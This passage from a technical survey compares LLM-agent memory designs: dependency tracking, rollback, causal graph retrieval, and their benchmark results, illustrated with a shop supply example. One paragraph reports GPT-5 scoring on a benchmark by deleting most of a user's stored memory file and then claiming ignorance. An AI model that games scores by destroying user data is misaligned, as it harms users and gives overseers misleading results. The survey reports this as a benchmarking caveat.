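These early programs received their justifications in a form that software could check, but an LLM agent has to infer most of its justifications from ordinary text. *PACMI* (2026) describes its design as a truth maintenance system for natural-language memory, with two changes: a language model judges how new evidence bears on stored items, and each item has a degree of validity instead of being either in or out.

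### The update, step by step

StateGraph, the system in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, applies truth maintenance to an LLM agent's memory. To decide whether a link between two items is real, it has a model judge whether the second would still hold if the first failed and all other evidence stayed the same. The link is strict if the second would fail, and weak if the first only adds support or if something else already supports the second. When a fact changes, the update runs roughly as follows.

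1. **Settle the direct contradiction.** Mark "100 units will arrive on day 5" as outdated, and keep the old entry and its source.
2. **Follow the links one step.** They lead to the storage and the advert. Skip anything outside the period or conditions that the change covers, such as a separate order for next month.
3. **Look for other support.** It must be current, independent of the failed fact and sufficient. Twenty units from a neighbor would not be enough for the advert.
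4. **Set the new status.** Withdraw an item with a strict link and no other support, or mark it for recalculation if it is a derived figure. Mark an item with a weak link as uncertain. If other support exists, keep the item and record its new reason.
5. **Continue from each withdrawn item.** The advert leads to the helper. Don't continue from items that are merely uncertain, and stop when nothing else changes.
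6. **Hold the affected actions.** Any planned action that relies on a withdrawn item goes back for replanning.

This procedure finds what has lost its support, but the best response may be to restore that support. Another supplier who could deliver 100 units by day 5 would justify the storage, the advert and the helper again. If the shop can cancel the advert for free until day 4, the agent should spend day 3 looking for such a supplier.

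The researchers tested StateGraph on 50 cases they wrote, using DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Their main score is 100 if a system withdraws exactly the right items. StateGraph scored 79.5, compared with 59.5 for the same model with the full history in its prompt. For items three or more links from the change, the scores were 75.1 and 42.6. StateGraph's rate of wrong withdrawals rose from 5 to 21 percent without the check for other support, and to 25 percent when it withdrew everything the links reached.

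These results favor stored dependencies, but the study is small. The researchers ran no significance tests, did not record how many runs they made, and left out their results on the agent's actions. They also ran the model with its reasoning mode off, which probably hurt the full-context baseline.

StateGraph's search for possible links found only 62.5 percent of the true ones, but the missing links may matter less than this figure suggests. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), a language model recorded which memories materially supported each conclusion, and it mostly left out links that made no difference. Its links reached only about half of the conclusions derived from a fact, but 95 to 100 percent of those that were out of date after the fact changed. A random graph with the same number of links and the same accuracy repaired only 66 to 68 percent of these.

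The same study found a weakness in recording a link only when losing one fact would defeat the conclusion. Suppose two suppliers are each sending 100 units and the advert needs only one delivery. Losing either delivery would not invalidate the advert, so this rule would record no link to either supplier. If both canceled, the agent would have no link to lead it to the advert. StateGraph's weak links are a sensible precaution because they keep the advert connected to both deliveries.

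### How ordinary memory systems handle a change

*MEME*, by Seokwon Jung and colleagues, tests whether existing memory systems make such updates. It uses 100 simulated histories averaging about 35,000 tokens, half about a user's personal life and half about a software project. Each topic has one handmade dependency graph. The personal graph has 39 items and 34 arrows, and the software graph has 51 items and 27 arrows. The items have invented values, such as a medicine called Thrynexol, so a model can't answer from general knowledge.

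Two of the six kinds of question concern dependencies. In a Cascade question, a new value follows from a rule the user has stated. One user with tendinitis plans to switch to yoga if their health condition changes, and to work out at the Crysthene Pool if their exercise routine changes. When the tendinitis clears up, the correct answer to where they exercise becomes the pool, although the user never says so. In an Absence question, the user has said that one fact depends on another but hasn't given a new value for the dependent fact. If a team moves its software to a new hosting service, the old deployment command may no longer work, and the correct answer is that the command is uncertain.

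If $v$ depends on $u$, and $u$ now has the value $u^*$, the correct answer is

$$v^* = \begin{cases} \phi_v(u^*) & \text{if the user stated a rule } \phi_v \\ \text{uncertain} & \text{if not.} \end{cases}$$

For a chain, the software applies this formula one link at a time.

A system gets credit only if it answers correctly both before and after the change. Otherwise, a system that had lost the original fact could pass an Absence question by saying it didn't know. In a test with 128,000 tokens of irrelevant conversation, embedding search (a form of similarity retrieval) scored no more than 14 percent on Absence under this rule, but would have scored 63 percent without it.

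The main test used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025, for all the language work. The table also includes exact recall of a stated fact for comparison.

| Memory | Exact recall (%) | Cascade (%) | Absence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 100 | 3 | 3 |
| BM25 keyword search | 100 | 2 | 0 |
| Embedding search | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Mem0, which extracts facts | 67 | 3 | 0 |
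| Graphiti, a graph of dated relations | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| MD-flat, one text file that the model edits | 94 | 5 | 6 |
| Karpathy Wiki, articles compiled from daily logs | 11 | 1 | 3 |

The six memory systems averaged 3 percent on Cascade and 2 percent on Absence. They can't be the whole explanation for these low scores, because the model did no better with the complete history in its prompt. When it received only the relevant facts, it scored 74 percent on Cascade and 37 percent on Absence. It could often apply a rule in that case, but rarely did so when the rule and the change were part of a long conversation.

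Jung and colleagues traced one Cascade question through all six systems to find where each failed. The answer should have changed from Hyunwoo Nam to James Lee, but every system gave the old name, even though all six had stored the rule and the change. Graphiti and BM25 ranked the change too low to retrieve it. Karpathy Wiki had it in a daily log but answered from an article that contained only the rule and the old name. MD-flat read its file but failed to extract the relevant line. Embedding search and Mem0 retrieved the change, but the model still answered with the old name.

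### What helped and what did not

Most attempted fixes made little difference to Cascade scores. Automatically optimized prompts raised MD-flat's score on tracking the history of a fact from 30 to 92 percent, but left both dependency scores near zero. Retrieving up to 40 passages instead of five never raised the Cascade score above 2 percent, though the Absence score reached 24 percent with embedding search. Removing the irrelevant conversation didn't help. Neither did having Claude Sonnet 4 write the answers, apart from modest gains on Absence with the two search methods.

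Some systems scored higher when the prompt instructed the model to find the dependency rule, check whether the source had changed, and then answer. On 20 histories, embedding search rose from 3 to 34 percent on Cascade and from 0 to 42 percent on Absence, while Mem0 rose from 0 to 12 percent on Cascade and from 0 to 38 percent on Absence. MD-flat and Karpathy Wiki didn't improve, because the text they retrieved still didn't include the change. The near-zero scores are therefore partly due to the original prompt, which asked only for the value. But the new prompt supplies the method that the benchmark is meant to test, and it cut exact recall to 55 percent with both search methods.

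The largest gain came from having Claude Opus 4.7 maintain MD-flat's text file. In a separate test on 20 histories, with Sonnet 4 writing the answers, this setup scored 32 percent on Cascade and 60 percent on Absence. Opus wrote each rule on its own line, beginning with "Contingency". When the user's tendinitis cleared up, Opus checked those lines and recorded the yoga and the pool as current facts. When the software team changed its hosting service, Opus removed the facts that depended on the old one and added a note to ask for new ones. Opus did not help Mem0 or Graphiti in the same way, because both break text into small facts and lose the conditions attached to them.

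With Opus, the system cost $1.52 per history, about 23 times as much as with GPT-4.1-mini. Opus also paraphrased and reorganized as it wrote, so exact recall fell from 95 to 60 percent and recall of a fact's earlier values fell from 70 to 20 percent.

An Absence score can be misleading. GPT-5 scored 28 percent, but often by deleting the evidence. In one history, it replaced a 4,440-character file with 236 characters about the latest news, deleting the user's commute and 31 other entries. It then answered that it had no information about the commute, which happened to be correct because the user had just moved.

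Sonnet 4 scored only 60 percent on Cascade and 80 percent on Absence when given just the relevant facts, so these scores are fairer comparisons for the Opus file than 100 percent. They aren't strict limits, because once the file contains the new value, the answering model only has to look it up. Scores also depend on the answering model. Opus 4.7 scored 93 percent on Cascade and 73 percent on Absence when given the relevant facts, and three reruns of the Opus file with Sonnet 4.6 writing the answers averaged 38 and 43 percent.

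Real users may also be less explicit. When Jung and colleagues removed the wording that stated what would happen after a change, Sonnet 4.6's Absence score on the relevant facts fell from 64 to 20 percent, while its Cascade score fell only from 74 to 68 percent.

### Updating when writing or reasoning when reading

The Opus file works out the consequences when a change arrives. The alternative is to store the change and work out its consequences when a decision depends on them.

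| | Update dependent items when the change arrives | Work them out at each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Once per change, even for items that no decision will use | Again at every decision |
| Staleness | An item with a missing link stays out of date and looks current | No stored conclusions to go stale, but retrieval may return old facts with new ones |
| Wrong overwrites | One mistake affects every later decision that uses the item | A mistake affects one decision |

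Writing-time updates seem less expensive when compared with a strong model that rereads everything. Having Sonnet 4.6 read the whole history for each question cost $1.50 per history, almost the same as the $1.52 for the Opus file, and scored 5 percent on Cascade and 34 percent on Absence. The comparison is rough because the Sonnet run covered all 100 histories and the Opus run covered only 20. Writing the file accounted for $1.29 of its cost, so with twice as many questions the file would cost about $1.75, while rereading would cost about $3.

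Retrieval can return an outdated fact even when the current one is in the store. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that agents using retrieval received old and new values together and averaged them, asked the user, or picked the old one. For facts that often change, such as addresses and schedules, it provisionally recommends a memory that overwrites its state.

Overwriting can also delete facts that a new statement doesn't affect. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method in which a model looks at the five stored facts closest to each new statement and decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete them. For 13 percent of the facts in question, such deletions left no version among the retrieved results. In the shop example, the model might delete the price because the supplier canceled.

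An agent that overwrites its notes can also lose the record of its own mistakes. *AMBER* (2026) compared web agents that rewrote their memory with agents that only added to it. When agents rewrote their memory, the environment's feedback on an action was still there five steps later in fewer than 1 percent of runs. After an action was first rejected, these agents repeated it 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added.

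*MoM* (2026) combines the two approaches. It maintains one current value for each fact, keeps every replaced value with its source, and restores the old value if someone retracts the update. If two messages give different rooms for a meeting and it is unclear which is right, it keeps both until a later message shows which one is correct.

It seems best for the shop's agent to leave its log untouched and update the storage, advert and helper entries as soon as the supplier cancels, because several decisions rely on those entries. Before an expensive step, such as paying for a new advert, the agent would also check the relevant entry against the original messages.

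### When old entries do more harm than good

An untouched log can still harm an agent that treats every entry as current. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents that had to choose the right tool for each task. Partway through, the environment began to accept a different tool without notice. During this period, an agent whose memory kept every old entry active succeeded 21 percent of the time, while an agent with no memory succeeded 31 percent of the time. An agent using TEPA, a memory that withdraws entries when evidence goes against them, succeeded 95 percent of the time.

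The result may not hold for LLM agents, because a fixed program chose the actions, and an LLM that kept failing might well have tried another tool. A memory that stored only the latest successful tool for each kind of task also scored 21 percent, even though it accumulated no old entries. The harm therefore came from failures having no effect on the stored success, and an append-only log could avoid it by marking that entry as doubtful.

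TEPA counts an entry's successes $s$ and failures $f$ and estimates its reliability as

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

TEPA withdraws an entry if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. Under this rule alone, an entry with 20 successes would need 49 failures to be withdrawn. TEPA therefore also withdraws an entry if its recent success rate, based on at least three outcomes, falls below 34 percent. It archives withdrawn entries and can restore them later.

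Zhou and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, in a separate test on facts that later statements replaced. An append-only memory scored 58 percent, while TEPA and a memory that kept only the latest value of each fact both scored 89 percent. They reported no result for the model without memory, so this test can't show that append-only memory is worse than none. On a much longer version of the test, append-only memory scored 35 percent and TEPA scored zero.

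TEPA also withdraws only entries about the same thing as the new evidence. It could replace the shop's delivery date, but it would leave the storage, the advert and the helper unchanged. It scored 4 percent on questions that required combining several facts.

### Returning to an earlier point

Sometimes what changes is the agent's view of its own work. After finding a faulty step, the agent needs to remove that step's influence from what it does next. In *Beyond Semantic Organization*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) built MAGE, a memory for this that stores the agent's history as a two-layer tree. The bottom layer contains every action and observation, and the top layer contains a summary of each completed subgoal, with pointers to the steps it covers. The agent's prompt includes the summaries along the current path, the steps since the last summary, and hints from abandoned branches.

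Four operations maintain the tree:

- **Grow** adds each new action and its result to the bottom layer.
- **Compress** replaces the steps of a completed subgoal in the prompt with a summary. It also runs if the unsummarized steps get too long.
- **Maintain** has a language model check the new summary and its steps against the task.
- **Revise** returns to an earlier boundary if the check fails or the agent notices a mistake. New steps then form a separate branch, and the reason for the failure becomes a hint.

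Suppose the shop's agent has completed the subgoal "choose a supplier" and then plans the launch for day 6, overlooking a message that the goods will arrive on day 9. Maintain finds the conflict when the agent summarizes the launch plan. Revise returns the agent to the end of the first subgoal, with a hint that the last plan advertised goods before they arrived.

Revise removes everything after the chosen boundary from the current path, rather than following dependencies as Stallman and Sussman's method does. If the agent also set a good price while planning the launch, Revise removes that decision too, and the agent has to recover it from the hints or make it again.

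Chen and colleagues tested MAGE on MemoryArena, the benchmark of tasks with linked sessions, using the open model Qwen3.6-27B. MAGE solved 255 of 701 tasks, 7.8 percentage points more than the full-context baseline, which solved 200. It beat the weakest memory system by 20.4 points. MAGE also used 55.1 percent fewer tokens than full context. Nearly all the extra successes came from travel, search and shopping tasks. MAGE solved one more mathematics problem than full context and the same number of physics problems.

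The researchers then removed one operation at a time. Here are the results for shopping and travel, with tokens per task in millions.

| Version | Shopping tasks solved, of 150 | Tokens | Travel tasks solved, of 270 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 50 | 1.53 | 14 | 3.21 |
| MAGE | 59 | 1.02 | 41 | 1.98 |
| Without Compress | 48 | 2.47 | 23 | 3.54 |
| Without Maintain | 49 | 0.89 | 27 | 1.26 |
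| Without Revise | 53 | 1.16 | 27 | 2.55 |

In travel, every reduced version still did better than full context, so organizing the history as a path seems to help there even without rollback. In shopping, the versions without Compress or Maintain did slightly worse than full context. Revise made a difference of six tasks in shopping, which could be chance, but 14 out of 41 in travel. About 67 percent of the errors in the travel tasks were corrected after a Revise, and the remaining errors came mainly from limits in the model's reasoning and the difficulty of the tasks.

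### What a rollback leaves behind

Revise changes the agent's position in its memory and the contents of its prompt, but nothing outside the agent. If the agent paid for an advert on day 6, returning its memory to an earlier point won't cancel the advert or refund the money.

A rollback can even make matters worse. Because the payment is no longer on the agent's current path, the agent may book a second advert without canceling the first. MAGE's hints about abandoned branches might prevent this, but a hint about what went wrong can't replace a list of commitments still in force. Keeping outside actions in a separate record that no rollback can remove would be safer.

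For each of those actions, the agent then needs a new action that offsets the old one. Database designers call this a compensating transaction. In the shop, the list might look like this after the supplier cancels and the agent fails to find a replacement:

| Earlier action | What remains | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for the order | The supplier has the money | Claim the refund and check that it arrives |
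| Leased storage from day 5 | The shop owes rent | Cancel the lease or sublet the space |
| Booked the advert for day 6 | The advert will run | Cancel or move it before the deadline |
| Hired the helper for day 6 | The helper expects to work | Cancel the shift, or offer other work and pay any fee |
| Set the price | The price is in force | None needed |

Some of these actions cost money, and some have a deadline. The agent should record the costs and deadlines when it makes a booking, because by day 3 the cheapest option may be a day from expiring. The refund is a new pending effect, with its own due date and a check that the money has arrived.

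Other actions cannot really be undone. If the supplier had canceled on day 7, the advert would already have run and the customers would have left with nothing. The agent could apologize and offer a discount, but its memory should still contain the failed launch because those customers will remember it.

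## Retrieving what a decision depends on

An update can only correct entries linked to the changed fact. If the shop's agent never linked its storage lease to the delivery, the lease still looks justified after the supplier cancels. When the rent falls due on day 4, the agent can still avoid the mistake if it finds the supplier's message among everything else it has stored.

### What similarity retrieval finds

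Most memory systems use similarity retrieval, which compares texts by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The software scores each entry's embedding $m$ against the query's embedding $q$,

$$\mathrm{sim}(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert m \rVert},$$

and puts the $k$ highest-scoring entries in the prompt.

For the query "Pay the storage lease due today?", the closest entries will be the lease itself, the landlord's reminders and a quote for a larger unit. The supplier's message, "We can't fulfil order 114 and will refund your card," will rank low because it shares few words with the lease and isn't about storage. The top results may also repeat one another, as *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, and three reminders from the landlord would fill three of the five places. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM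 Agents* (2026), similarity can be used to find what resembles the current situation but not what caused it.

Raising $k$ will eventually retrieve the supplier's message, along with a lot of text about storage. Another option is to store links and follow them.

### Following arrows from the decision

This search starts from the decision's own entry, and the wording of the other entries doesn't matter.

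1. Find the entry for the decision, here the lease.
2. Follow its arrows back to its preconditions. One step leads to the delivery on day 5, and a second leads to the order and the message canceling it.
3. If the agent may change the decision, follow the arrows forward to whatever relies on it.
4. Stop at a set depth.

The depth limit matters because the number of entries can grow very quickly. If every entry has $b$ arrows in the chosen direction, a search to depth $d$ returns up to

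$$N = 1 + b + b^2 + \cdots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1} - 1}{b - 1}$$

entries, including the first. The formula needs $b > 1$, and the true number is smaller when several chains lead to the same entry.

| Arrows per entry | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 40 | 121 |
| 5 | 6 | 31 | 156 | 781 |

At 100 tokens per entry, the last figure comes to 78,100 tokens, which is more than the average log in AMA-Bench.

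But a tight depth limit can stop the search before it reaches the cause. The helper's booking depends on the advert, which depends on the delivery, which depends on the order that the supplier canceled. A search to depth two from the booking would stop at the delivery. It is better to allow a greater depth and end each branch early when the agent can check a condition directly. If there are 100 units on the shelf, the advert no longer depends on where they came from.

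The search also needs a starting point. Many graph systems choose one by similarity, and *SYNAPSE* (2026) describes how they fail when the chosen point is in the wrong part of the graph. An agent reconsidering its lease can start from the lease's entry. A new proposal, such as the café's offer to buy all the stock, has no entry yet, so the agent has to start from something the proposal would change, such as the stock.

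### AMA-Agent

Zhao and colleagues combined both kinds of search in AMA-Agent. To build its memory, a language model reads the observation before each action, the action, and the observation after it. The model extracts the states of the environment and its objects, draws an arrow where one state seems to cause another, and adds undirected links between states and related objects. The software then merges these pieces into one graph and gives each node an embedding. In a web task about the birds in a BBC Earth video, for example, the model keeps the video, the penguins, the search page and the final report, but drops the page's layout code.

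To answer a question, AMA-Agent first fetches the five nodes most similar to the question. If a model judges that these are enough, it answers. Otherwise it chooses between two tools. Graph search collects neighboring nodes to a chosen depth, while in keyword search the model writes and runs a short program over the log. The model then answers from everything it has gathered.

AMA-Agent reads each pair separately, which keeps extraction errors local but makes delayed effects hard to record. The shop's order and its delivery are five days apart, so they never appear in the same pair. A chain of arrows could connect them only through an "order in transit" state, which the agent can't see by looking at the shelf.

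Here are AMA-Agent's scores with Qwen3-32B, as percentages of correct answers, along with two reduced versions and the full-context baseline.

| Version | Recall | Causal inference | State updating | State abstraction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA-Agent | 62 | 61 | 53 | 47 | 57 |
| Full-context baseline | 61 | 52 | 49 | 37 | 52 |
| AMA-Agent without its graph | 48 | 48 | 36 | 35 | 43 |
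| AMA-Agent without its search tools | 47 | 51 | 42 | 31 | 44 |

The best rival memory system scored 46 percent overall. AMA-Agent's lead over the full-context baseline came mainly from causal inference and state abstraction, though the baseline had to omit the middle of long logs.

AMA-Agent also improved task completion. In TextWorld, its success rate was 51.5 percent in one of the paper's tables and 50.5 percent in another, compared with 47.5 percent for the full-context baseline. On database tasks, it was 26.2 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for the baseline. Zhao and colleagues argue that the graph becomes more valuable as causal chains get longer. The TextWorld results fit this argument only loosely, because the lead was largest on medium tasks. AMA-Agent was one point behind the baseline on easy tasks, then ahead by six points on medium tasks, three on hard ones and four on very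 hard ones.

### Did the causal arrows produce the gain?

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the reduced versions that representing causality is critical for agent memory, but their data give several reasons to doubt this.

In a sample of 200 questions, AMA-Agent used graph search for only 10 percent and keyword search for 23.5 percent. Similarity retrieval was enough for most of the rest. Removing the graph lowered the score by 14 points, but graph search would explain only about ten of those points even if every search had turned a wrong answer into a right one.

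Removing the graph also removed the extracted states, because the reduced version searched the original log by similarity. It scored 43 percent, almost the same as the 42 percent for ordinary embedding search. The score fell no more on causal questions (13 points) than on recall questions (14 points).

The published prompts are another reason to doubt that the memory is a causal graph. The prompt for building memory instructs the model to pick out key turns and copy commands, values and error messages exactly, but not to draw causal arrows. The prompt for graph search has the model request turns by number, such as turn 5 with the two turns before it and the one after. An agent that followed these prompts might have an excellent memory, but it would be a well-chosen excerpt of the log with a way to look at nearby turns, not a causal graph.

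The missing experiment would keep the extracted states and delete only the arrows between them. Later studies offer some indirect evidence. *MESA* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, tested AMA-Agent again. With Qwen3-32B, AMA-Agent scored 65 percent on causal questions, higher than any other method and 13 points above the full-context baseline. With the newer Gemma-4-31B, it scored 62 percent, two points below the baseline, and the two were nearly level across all questions. The memory didn't seem to help the stronger model on causal questions.

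Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, built a memory without causal links. It stores every step in its original wording, selects steps that share words with the question, and adds nearby steps in order until it reaches 26,000 tokens. With Qwen3-32B it scored 69.8 percent on AMA-Bench, compared with 65.0 percent for the full-context baseline in the same setup. That baseline score is 13 points higher than the one Zhao and colleagues reported, so the two studies' overall scores aren't comparable. But both studies found a gain of about five points over their own baseline, though only Zhao and colleagues' memory used causal links.

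### MAGMA: choosing arrows by the type of question

Explaining why something happened requires different links between events than working out when it happened. *MAGMA* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps four graphs of the same events. The semantic graph connects similar events, the temporal graph puts them in order, the causal graph points from causes to effects, and the entity graph connects events to the people and things involved. MAGMA adds each new event to the temporal graph immediately. A language model looks for causal and entity links later, in the background, so the agent doesn't have to wait.

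When a question arrives, a classifier labels it "why", "when" or "entity". The software finds starting points by combining searches by meaning, keyword and time. From each event $n_i$ it scores every neighbor $n_j$:

$$S(n_j \mid n_i, q) = \exp\big(\lambda_1\, \phi(\text{link type}, \text{question type}) + \lambda_2\, \mathrm{sim}(n_j, q)\big).$$

The first term rewards the kind of link that suits the question, and the second rewards similarity to the question.

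Suppose the owner asks why the shop's customers left with nothing. Let both $\lambda$ values be 1, and suppose that for "why" questions causal links have a weight of 1 and semantic links a weight of 0.2. The supplier's message has a causal link and a similarity of 0.2, so it scores $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$. An earlier advert has a semantic link and a similarity of 0.7, so it scores $e^{0.9} \approx 2.5$. MAGMA would follow the causal link even though the advert is more similar to the question. It keeps only the few highest-scoring events at each step and stops at a maximum depth or number of events, which prevents the growth shown earlier. For a "why" question, it then lists causes before effects in the prompt.

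With GPT-4o-mini, MAGMA scored 0.700 on the LoCoMo conversation test, compared with 0.590 for Nemori, the next-best system, and 0.481 for the full-context baseline. On the longer conversations of LongMemEval, MAGMA scored 61.2 percent using at most 4,200 tokens per question, while the baseline scored 55.0 percent using about 101,000.

Most of MAGMA's lead over Nemori came from LoCoMo's adversarial questions, which are designed to trick the agent. MAGMA scored 0.742 on these and Nemori 0.325. Without them, MAGMA's lead shrinks to at most two points. Nemori scored higher on questions that require combining several pieces of evidence, 0.569 to 0.528.

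Jiang and colleagues also removed parts of MAGMA one at a time. The score fell to 0.637 when it no longer chose links by question type, 0.644 without causal links, 0.647 without the temporal graph and 0.666 without entity links. These tests isolate the effect of each part better than AMA-Agent's do because the stored events stay the same. They suggest that causal links help, but hardly more than knowing the order of events. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the causal links were correct. Conversations also contain few of the delayed effects that matter in a shop.

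### ActMem: using a fact that conflicts with a plan

An agent needs to find the right entry and recognize how it affects the plan. *ActMem* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks where to buy sago palms, having mentioned in an earlier conversation a teething puppy that chews everything. Sago palms are poisonous to dogs, so a good assistant would warn the user instead of recommending a garden center.

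ActMem extracts facts from the conversation and groups them by topic. A language model proposes causal links within each group and each session. GPT-2 Large, a much older model, then checks each link by measuring how much easier the second fact is to predict after the first:

$$S = L(f_j \mid \text{neutral opening}) - L(f_j \mid f_i\ \text{"As a result,"}),$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction error. ActMem keeps links that score above 0.2. This removes many implausible pairs, but predictability doesn't establish cause. In the earlier warehouse log, a reminder made same-day shipping much easier to predict and had no effect on it.

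ActMem's retrieval step is more original. It fetches 20 facts by similarity, then uses a model to predict what could go wrong if the user went ahead. It searches again with that prediction and adds the neighbors of the facts it finds. For the shop's lease, the model might predict that the shop would pay for empty space if the goods never came. Searching with that sentence is much more likely to find the supplier's cancellation than searching for "storage lease", even if the memory has no link between the lease and the cancellation.

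To test this, Zhang and colleagues built ActMemEval, a set of 327 questions about simulated conversations averaging 120,000 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the chains of events, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked them, and three researchers reviewed every example. The stored facts may reveal a health risk, an impractical plan, a clash of time or place, a missing resource, a conflict with someone's preferences, or something the user already owns and could reuse.

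With DeepSeek-V3, similarity retrieval found 85.6 percent of the needed evidence, but the model answered only 61.8 percent of the questions correctly. With ActMem, it answered 76.5 percent correctly, although only 71.7 percent of the evidence was retrieved. So in this test similarity retrieval usually found the relevant facts, which were less similar to the questions than in LoCoMo or LongMemEval, but the model often failed to use them.

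ActMem's question about what could go wrong may account for much of its advantage, since five of the six categories involve a problem. In the sixth, where the user could reuse something, ActMem scored 61.1 percent and the best rival 83.3 percent, though these figures seem to rest on only 18 test questions. Zhang and colleagues gave the rival systems brief instructions to reason about the facts, but didn't add the same question and second search to similarity retrieval.

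Removing the causal links lowered answer accuracy more than removing any other part, which is some evidence that they help. The number of semantic links made little difference to accuracy, which rose only from 75.3 to 76.5 percent when a looser threshold gave each fact an average of about 20 semantic links instead of two.

### Causal Memory Intervention: testing an entry in the prompt

Another approach is to try each entry and see whether the answer improves. Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, calls this Causal Memory Intervention. After a broad search for candidates, the model answers the question with no memory, with one entry $m$, and with an altered version of that entry. A program scores the three answers:

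$$\text{utility}(m) = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{none}}, \qquad \text{stability}(m) = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{altered}}.$$

The method keeps an entry if its utility is above zero and its stability is at least zero. For instance, if the shop's agent scores 0.4 on the lease question without memory, 0.9 with the supplier's message and 0.5 with an altered version of it, the message has a utility of 0.5 and a stability of 0.4, so the method keeps it.

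"Causal" here refers to an entry's effect on the model's output. A false note that the supplier has canceled could change the agent's decision as much as a true one. An entry recording a real cause of the shop's problem would have zero utility if the prompt already included that information. Changing the prompt only shows what influences the agent. To learn whether the late delivery caused the lost sales, the agent would have to change the delivery in a replay or a simulation.

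Srivastava tested Causal Memory Intervention with GPT-4.1 on 87 questions adapted from LoCoMo, with 89 useful, 348 irrelevant and 54 deliberately misleading memory entries. It scored 0.846, a negligible lead over similarity retrieval at 0.839, while the full history scored 0.515 and no memory 0.429. The first two methods differed more clearly in the entries they selected, with similarity retrieval picking 53 of the 54 misleading ones (calculated from the reported rate) and Causal Memory Intervention picking none. Since their scores were so close, the model evidently coped with most of the misleading entries.

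These results also depend on information that a working agent wouldn't have. The program scores the trial answers against the correct answer, and the method uses labels that mark some entries as harmful. Srivastava acknowledges that a practical version would have to predict the labels. It would also need a substitute for the correct answer, because an agent that knew the answer wouldn't need to search its memory.

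Testing entries one at a time can miss facts that matter only together. Suppose one entry shows that the lease was for order 114, and another shows that the supplier canceled order 114. Either entry alone might leave the decision unchanged, so both could have zero utility. The benchmark hardly tests this because it has little more than one useful entry per question. The method also takes a lot of computation, since ten candidates require 21 trial answers before the final one.

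For now, it is most useful as an offline check. A developer can take past decisions with known good answers, add or remove memory entries, and see which kinds mislead the agent.

### Choosing a search, and signs that it is failing

The best search depends on what the agent needs to know.

| Question | Search to try first | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| What do I know about this supplier? | Similarity, plus keywords for exact names and numbers | Several near-identical entries, or entries on the topic that don't affect the decision |
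| Can I still go ahead with this step? | Arrows back from the decision | No preconditions for a step that clearly has some, or far more entries than the agent can check |
| What else must change? | Arrows forward from the changed fact | The same few plans come back whatever changed, or an affected plan never appears |
| Why did this happen, and when? | Causal links for "why" and time order for "when", as in MAGMA | A "why" question returns a timeline, or a cause dated after its effect |
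| Does this new plan conflict with anything? | Ask what could go wrong, then search again, as in ActMem | Warnings that no stored fact supports, or missed opportunities |
| How many times did this happen? | A program that counts over the whole log | A total based only on the retrieved entries |
| Does this entry help the agent decide? | Answers with and without it, on past cases | Gains that disappear on new cases, or pairs of entries that help only together |

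Counting needs its own method because a model can miscount events even when it has retrieved all of them. When Yang, Xue and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B all 150 steps of a log, it miscounted five of eight kinds of action. They then had a model specify what to count and ordinary software do the counting. This raised accuracy from 82.8 to 93.8 percent on 645 generated questions about combining events. They traced 104 errors on AMA-Bench questions to this method. The largest category, with 51 errors, was wrong specifications, such as a search for "drawer 1" that also counted drawer 10.

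Many decisions need more than one search. Zhao, Chen and colleagues tested five kinds of memory on AMA-Bench: summaries, a time-ordered store, a knowledge graph, embedding search and keyword search of the original log. The graph alone scored 32.7 percent and summaries alone 57.7 percent. A selector that learned to combine about three of the five for each question scored 65.1 percent. Using all five scored 63.7 percent and needed 70 percent more text. When the selector could choose only one, it scored 57.0 percent, slightly less than always using the summaries. The shop's agent might therefore follow arrows back from the lease and run a similarity search for the order number, in case a link is missing.

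Some failures are hard to detect from the answer alone. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026), a design paper without measurements, warns that if a link is labeled "caused by" when one event merely followed another, the search will return a confident but false explanation. It also warns that an agent's guess about why a deal stalled can later be retrieved as a fact if the entry has lost its source. Graph search can also return a rule without the change that triggers it, as happened in *MEME*. Each retrieved link should therefore come with its condition, its source and the latest entry about that condition, so the agent can check all three before acting.

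## Planning with a model of the environment

An agent that has retrieved every link behind a decision still has to choose between actions. The shop's links show that sales need stock and that stock comes from orders, but not whether to reorder on day 5 or day 9. To compare those options, the agent needs a world model, which predicts what comes next from the current situation and an action.

### Running dependencies forward

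The causal links recommended earlier describe one plan, so a link from this week's delivery to this week's advert doesn't show what a second order would do. A world model needs general rules, such as the precondition and effect rules of planning languages, and a current state to apply them to. That state has to include pending effects, or the model's predictions will leave out effects that have been triggered but haven't happened yet.

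Here is a small world model of the shop's stock, written in Python. Customers want 15 units a day, and each order of 100 units takes five days.

```python
def next_day(state, action):
    day = state["day"] + 1
    pending = list(state["pending"])
    if action == "order":
        pending.append((state["day"] + 5, 100))
    sold = min(15, state["stock"])
    arrived = sum(units for due, units in pending if due == day)
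    return {
        "day": day,
        "stock": state["stock"] - sold + arrived,
        "pending": [(due, units) for due, units in pending if due > day],
        "lost": state["lost"] + 15 - sold,
    }
```

If the shop has 75 units on day 0 and orders that morning, repeated calls reproduce the stock levels worked out earlier, including the 100 units on day 5.

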